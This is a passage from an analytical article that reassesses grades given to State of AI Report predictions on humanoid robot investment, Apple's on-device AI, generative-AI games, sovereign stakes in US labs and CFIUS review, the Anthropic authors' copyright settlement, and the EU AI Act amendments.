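This explains how funding could grow without customers, but not why it grew in 2025 in particular. The team attributes the timing to "narrative gravity", meaning that advances in AI models had made general-purpose robots seem newly plausible. That may well be right, but it is easy to say afterwards, and a forecaster would need a way to measure narrative gravity beforehand.

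The commercial half of the prediction may yet prove true. The team is watching whether customers renew after a trial, how often a person has to step in, and what maintenance costs. Robot software has improved. Benaich cites a 2026 model from Skild that performs unfamiliar tasks after watching a video. It scored 66% on the company's own measure, compared with 9% for a version given written instructions. That result is about robots in general and is little evidence of whether anyone will buy a humanoid. The prediction was about investment, so it would still be a miss even if every humanoid company later failed.

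### Apple and on-device AI

Prediction 8 was that Apple's research would accelerate momentum around on-device AI. An on-device model has to fit in a phone's memory. One way to shrink it is quantisation, which stores each of the model's numbers, or parameters, less precisely. Microsoft's phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and takes up about 1.8GB at four bits per parameter, compared with more than 7GB at the usual sixteen. The 2024 deck describes this model alongside Apple's MobileCLIP, which matches images with text quickly on a phone, and small models from Hugging Face. Several companies were therefore doing this work, but Benaich and Chalmers singled out Apple in their prediction.

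The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* credits the growth of on-device AI to small open-weight models and new computers and phones with built-in AI chips, not to Apple's research. One of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, runs on an ordinary machine with 16GB of memory. Apple released its own AI features in stages to a lukewarm reception, and its rebuilt Siri assistant was delayed until 2026. The report's team had taken Apple's good research papers as a sign that a good product would follow.

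In September 2025, just before the prediction period ended, Apple's new iPhone software let app developers use the company's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters, for free. This made a small language model available to a huge number of apps, so there is some case for crediting Apple. But the release came too late to have driven the year's momentum, and other companies' small models were already popular by then.

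On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini, including those behind a more personal Siri due that year. The post-mortem incorrectly says that Apple "confirmed" a price of roughly $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The companies' joint statement gave no price or model size, and both figures come from a Bloomberg report of November 2025.

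If the reported size is right, the model is far too large for a phone. At four bits per parameter, it would take up 600GB, more than 300 times as much as phi-3.5-mini. It would run on Apple's servers, under a system the company designed to keep users' data private, while smaller models handle simpler tasks on the device. The deal therefore moved Siri further from what Benaich and Chalmers had predicted, but it came three months too late to affect the grade. When the team wrote its post-mortem, it was still waiting to see whether the new Siri would "ship well".

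The team's own rules allowed a partial, but a miss is the better grade. Without Apple, the prediction is only that on-device AI would gain momentum, which was already happening when Benaich and Chalmers wrote it.

### Games built on generative AI

The scorecard's only explanation for prediction 10 is "Not yet." The prediction required a game in which generative AI was central, not just used to make it, and which reached break-out status, presumably meaning that it became a hit well beyond people interested in AI.

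The big commercial games of 2025 do not meet the first condition. *inZOI*, a life simulation by the South Korean publisher Krafton, sold a million copies within a week of its release in March and peaked at about 87,000 simultaneous players on Steam, the main shop for PC games. Players can use AI to generate clothing patterns from text or objects from a photograph, and can let a small language model guide their characters. But these features are additions to a game that otherwise works much like *The Sims*. Its audience was also modest for a break-out hit. *Schedule I*, which came out the same month and was largely the work of one developer, peaked at more than 450,000 simultaneous players.

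*Fortnite* had a far larger audience. In May 2025 its players could recruit Darth Vader and have spoken conversations with him, powered by a language model and an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. *Fortnite* probably introduced more people to talking with an AI character than any other game that year. But it had been hugely popular since 2018, and Vader was only a temporary addition.

*Death by AI* fits the prediction much better. In this party game on the chat service Discord, players type how they would escape from a deadly situation, and a language model decides whether they survive, so the game can't work without the model. It attracted millions of players, and a grader who looked only at that number could reasonably have given the prediction a partial or even a hit. The miss is defensible because people play the game for a few minutes with friends in an app they already have open,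 and it never became widely known the way *Schedule I* did. But this miss is the least certain of the three, and "Not yet" doesn't show whether the team considered this game.

A more ambitious kind of game, in which a model generates the whole world as the player moves through it, was still a research project. The 2024 deck describes an early version, Genie, which Google DeepMind trained on 30,000 hours of footage from platform games. The model learned to infer which action connected one frame to the next, and could then generate the next frame when a player chose an action. By August 2025 its successor, Genie 3, could generate a world in real time from a written description, but only a small group of testers could use it. The world also stayed consistent for only a few minutes, while a game needs one that still reflects what the player did an hour ago.

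The team tried again in its next list, predicting that a real-time generative game would be the year's most-watched game on the streaming site Twitch. This prediction was much harder to meet, but anyone could check it. From January to the start of September 2026, the five most-watched games were *League of Legends*, *Counter-Strike*, *GTA V*, *Valorant* and *World of Warcraft*, the newest of which came out in 2020.

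## State investment, training data and the EU AI Act

Predictions 1, 3 and 4 each tie an event to a cause or a consequence, which gives them several ways to fail.

### Sovereign money and security reviews

For prediction 1 to come true, a sovereign state had to invest at least $10B in a large US AI lab, and the investment had to trigger a national security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, carries out such reviews. According to Lexology's *USA Foreign Investment Review* (2025), CFIUS has statutory authority to review deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also covered some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, inside technical information or a say in decisions.

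Most investors notify CFIUS voluntarily, since approval protects them from having to sell later. One exception, according to Compute Law Blog, is that a state-backed investor must file if it acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business, counting the combined holdings of all that state's funds and agencies. A $10B investment in OpenAI would have fallen well short of that, at about 6% of the company's $157B valuation in its October 2024 funding round. A review would probably have happened only if a cautious investor had filed voluntarily or a suspicious official had started one.

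US officials were already suspicious of Gulf wealth funds when Benaich and Chalmers wrote the prediction. In 2023, Bloomberg Law's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* reported that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, had asked several of the funds for access to their internal books, and that the funds had resisted.

The team gave a partial grade because HUMAIN and Stargate UAE were infrastructure partnerships, not investments in labs. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models in the kingdom. Stargate UAE is a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Both projects use Gulf money to pay for buildings and American chips in the Gulf. Neither involves a foreign state buying part of an American lab, so CFIUS has no lab investment to review.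 The US government did have to license the chip exports, which is a national security decision but not a review of foreign investment.

Sovereign investors did buy direct stakes in labs during the window, though the team didn't mention this in its reason. In December 2024, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Oman's sovereign fund joined a $6B round for xAI. Qatar's fund also joined Anthropic's $13B round in September 2025, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. In the first days of October 2025, MGX was among the buyers when OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6B of shares.

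The announcements gave the size of each deal but not each investor's share. Even so, the xAI and OpenAI deals were too small to include a $10B investment. In Anthropic's round, $10B from Qatar would have left only $3B for the three firms that led it and more than a dozen other investors. So the first condition was almost certainly not met.

There is also no public sign that CFIUS reviewed any of these stakes, though this is weaker evidence because CFIUS keeps its cases confidential. But US policy had moved towards making foreign investment easier. In May 2025, according to the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the Treasury created a pilot programme to speed up approvals for known foreign investors, something the UAE had reportedly long lobbied for. President Ford created CFIUS in the 1970s partly out of fear of what Gulf states would buy with their oil money. Fifty years later,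 the US government was actively soliciting that money, according to the think tank CEPA. Anthropic, by contrast, at first ruled out taking Gulf money, partly on national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

The closest match for the second condition is the stake in Cerebras taken by G42, a Gulf investor close to the state. Cerebras is an American AI chip start-up that depended on G42 for most of its revenue. CFIUS reviewed the stake and cleared it in March 2025. But the stake was worth about $335M, and Cerebras is a chip maker, not an AI lab. The deal would still have been a better argument for a partial grade than HUMAIN or Stargate UAE, neither of which involved a stake in a lab or a known CFIUS review.

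A miss would have been a better grade than a partial. A partial allows for one failed condition, but here the conditions on size and review both failed. The only part that came true was that Gulf states put money into American AI, and MGX had already done that when it joined OpenAI's round a week before the prediction.

No deal known by December 2026 meets both conditions either, though the first has become much easier to meet. MGX co-led a $30B round for Anthropic in early 2026 and joined its $65B round that spring, and Semafor lists it as a shareholder in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. HUMAIN put $3B into xAI. Anthropic raised $81.3B in its November IPO, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). A single state could have supplied $10B in any of the three Anthropic deals without outsiders noticing. MGX has the means, since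 it closed a fund of roughly $49B in July, according to the newsletter Aroko.

### Training data and the courts

Prediction 3 was that frontier labs would meaningfully change how they collect data after cases began reaching trial. Benaich's team graded it a hit, citing Anthropic's $1.5B settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid content partnerships.

The settlement ended *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept all the digital copies in a central library and selected sets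 of them to train its models.

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for it. Alsup considered three kinds of copies separately:

- Copies made to train models were fair use. Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.
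- Scans of books that Anthropic had bought were also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy and Anthropic didn't pass the scans on.
- Pirated copies kept in the library were not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and buying some of them later did not excuse the earlier theft.

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, so he did not rule on that.

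The final list of books in the case has 482,460 titles. If Anthropic had lost at trial, it would have owed about $362M at the usual legal minimum of $750 per title, or about $72B at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. A loss could have bankrupted the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Anthropic asked an appeals court in mid-August 2025 to halt the trial and announced a deal on 26 August, as the docket in Law360's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic, PBC* shows. The trial would have begun in December, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*.

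So the threat of a trial very probably produced the settlement, but that case never went to trial. *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about a model that generates images, went to trial at the High Court in London in June 2025, which barely satisfies the words "begin reaching trial". But it gave labs little reason to change. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge ruled mostly for Stability in November, after the grading.

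The harder condition is that frontier labs changed how they collect data. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic promised to pay $1.5B in four instalments and, within 30 days of final judgment, to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate collections, unless it has another legal duty to keep them. It may keep the books it scanned. The authors gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and kept any claims about what Claude writes. The agreement doesn't license future training or set rules for how Anthropic collects books in future.

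Anthropic also stated in the agreement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, deleting the files affects the company's stored data more than the data used to train its products.

Anthropic had already changed how it collected books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, its staff had become wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. Turvey briefly asked publishers about licences, then began buying printed books in bulk. This closely matches the change Benaich and Chalmers predicted, and legal risk helped to cause it, but it started six months before the authors sued and eight months before the prediction window opened.

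OpenAI's partnerships were not new either. In 2023 the State of AI Report graded a different prediction a hit, citing OpenAI's six-year licence for Shutterstock's images. During the window OpenAI signed further deals, including with the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. These let ChatGPT show and link to the newspapers' articles, which is different from gathering training data. The law firm Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* mentions OpenAI's own case against the Authors Guild as ongoing.

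A partial would fit better than a hit, because the prediction was that labs would change how they collect training data, and the team didn't name one that had. There is still a reasonable argument for the hit. After the summer of 2025, every lab knew that one federal judge accepted buying and scanning books but not pirating them, and that piracy had cost a competitor about $3,000 a book, so it would be surprising if none had adjusted.

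Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the listed books, an unusually high share. Two groups of lawyers appealed only over fees, and an author who objected to the terms also appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement filed new suits.

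Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the first payments went out in the last week of November. They were about $2,200 a book, roughly 70% of the total for each book. Authors and publishers split the money equally by default. Anthropic's last payment, of $450M, wasn't due until 2027, but the agreement brings the date forward if the company raises at least $10B by going public. Entangled Text therefore expects the payment within 30 days of the November share sale.

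### Europe's AI law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Ten weeks later, Benaich and Chalmers predicted that its early implementation would be softer than anticipated because lawmakers feared they had gone too far. The law's requirements apply in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI started in February 2025, as did a requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, followed in August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026.

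The team justified its partial grade by saying that the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying on a voluntary code first. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act itself, sets out the staged dates and provides for codes of practice. Anyone who had read the law in October 2024 could have anticipated both, so neither shows that implementation was softer than expected.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they follow the law, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it some other way. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

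Those duties began on time on 2 August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026, a delay set in the original law. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause.

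The evidence for the predicted cause is stronger. In November 2024, a month into the window, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to cut the burden of regulation. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, traces the later changes to the AI Act to this declaration. The leaders meant EU rules in general, but they clearly worried that the rules had become too heavy.

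The EU softened the AI Act after the prediction had been graded. On 19 November 2025, six weeks after the prediction window closed, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in May 2026. The final text was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before the high-risk rules were due to start.

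| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
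| National test schemes for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems is the largest concession, but some of the Act's requirements also changed. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support their learning. Machinery is now exempt from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can add similar requirements under a separate machinery law.

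The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delays to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance a burden "heavier than expected". This explanation is about readiness rather than flaws in the rules, but two other parts of the text come close to an admission of overreach. The law describes strict training duties as unsuitable for some companies, and it narrows the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked making systems high-risk "beyond what is justified".

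The amendments also made parts of the Act stricter. They added the new ban and, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. They did not change the dates of the rules that matter most to the frontier labs, those for the most capable models.

Prediction 4 would have been correct over a two-year window. Within the twelve months, European leaders were worried, as predicted, but had not yet softened the Act. Partial is therefore the right grade, though for a different reason from the one the team gave.
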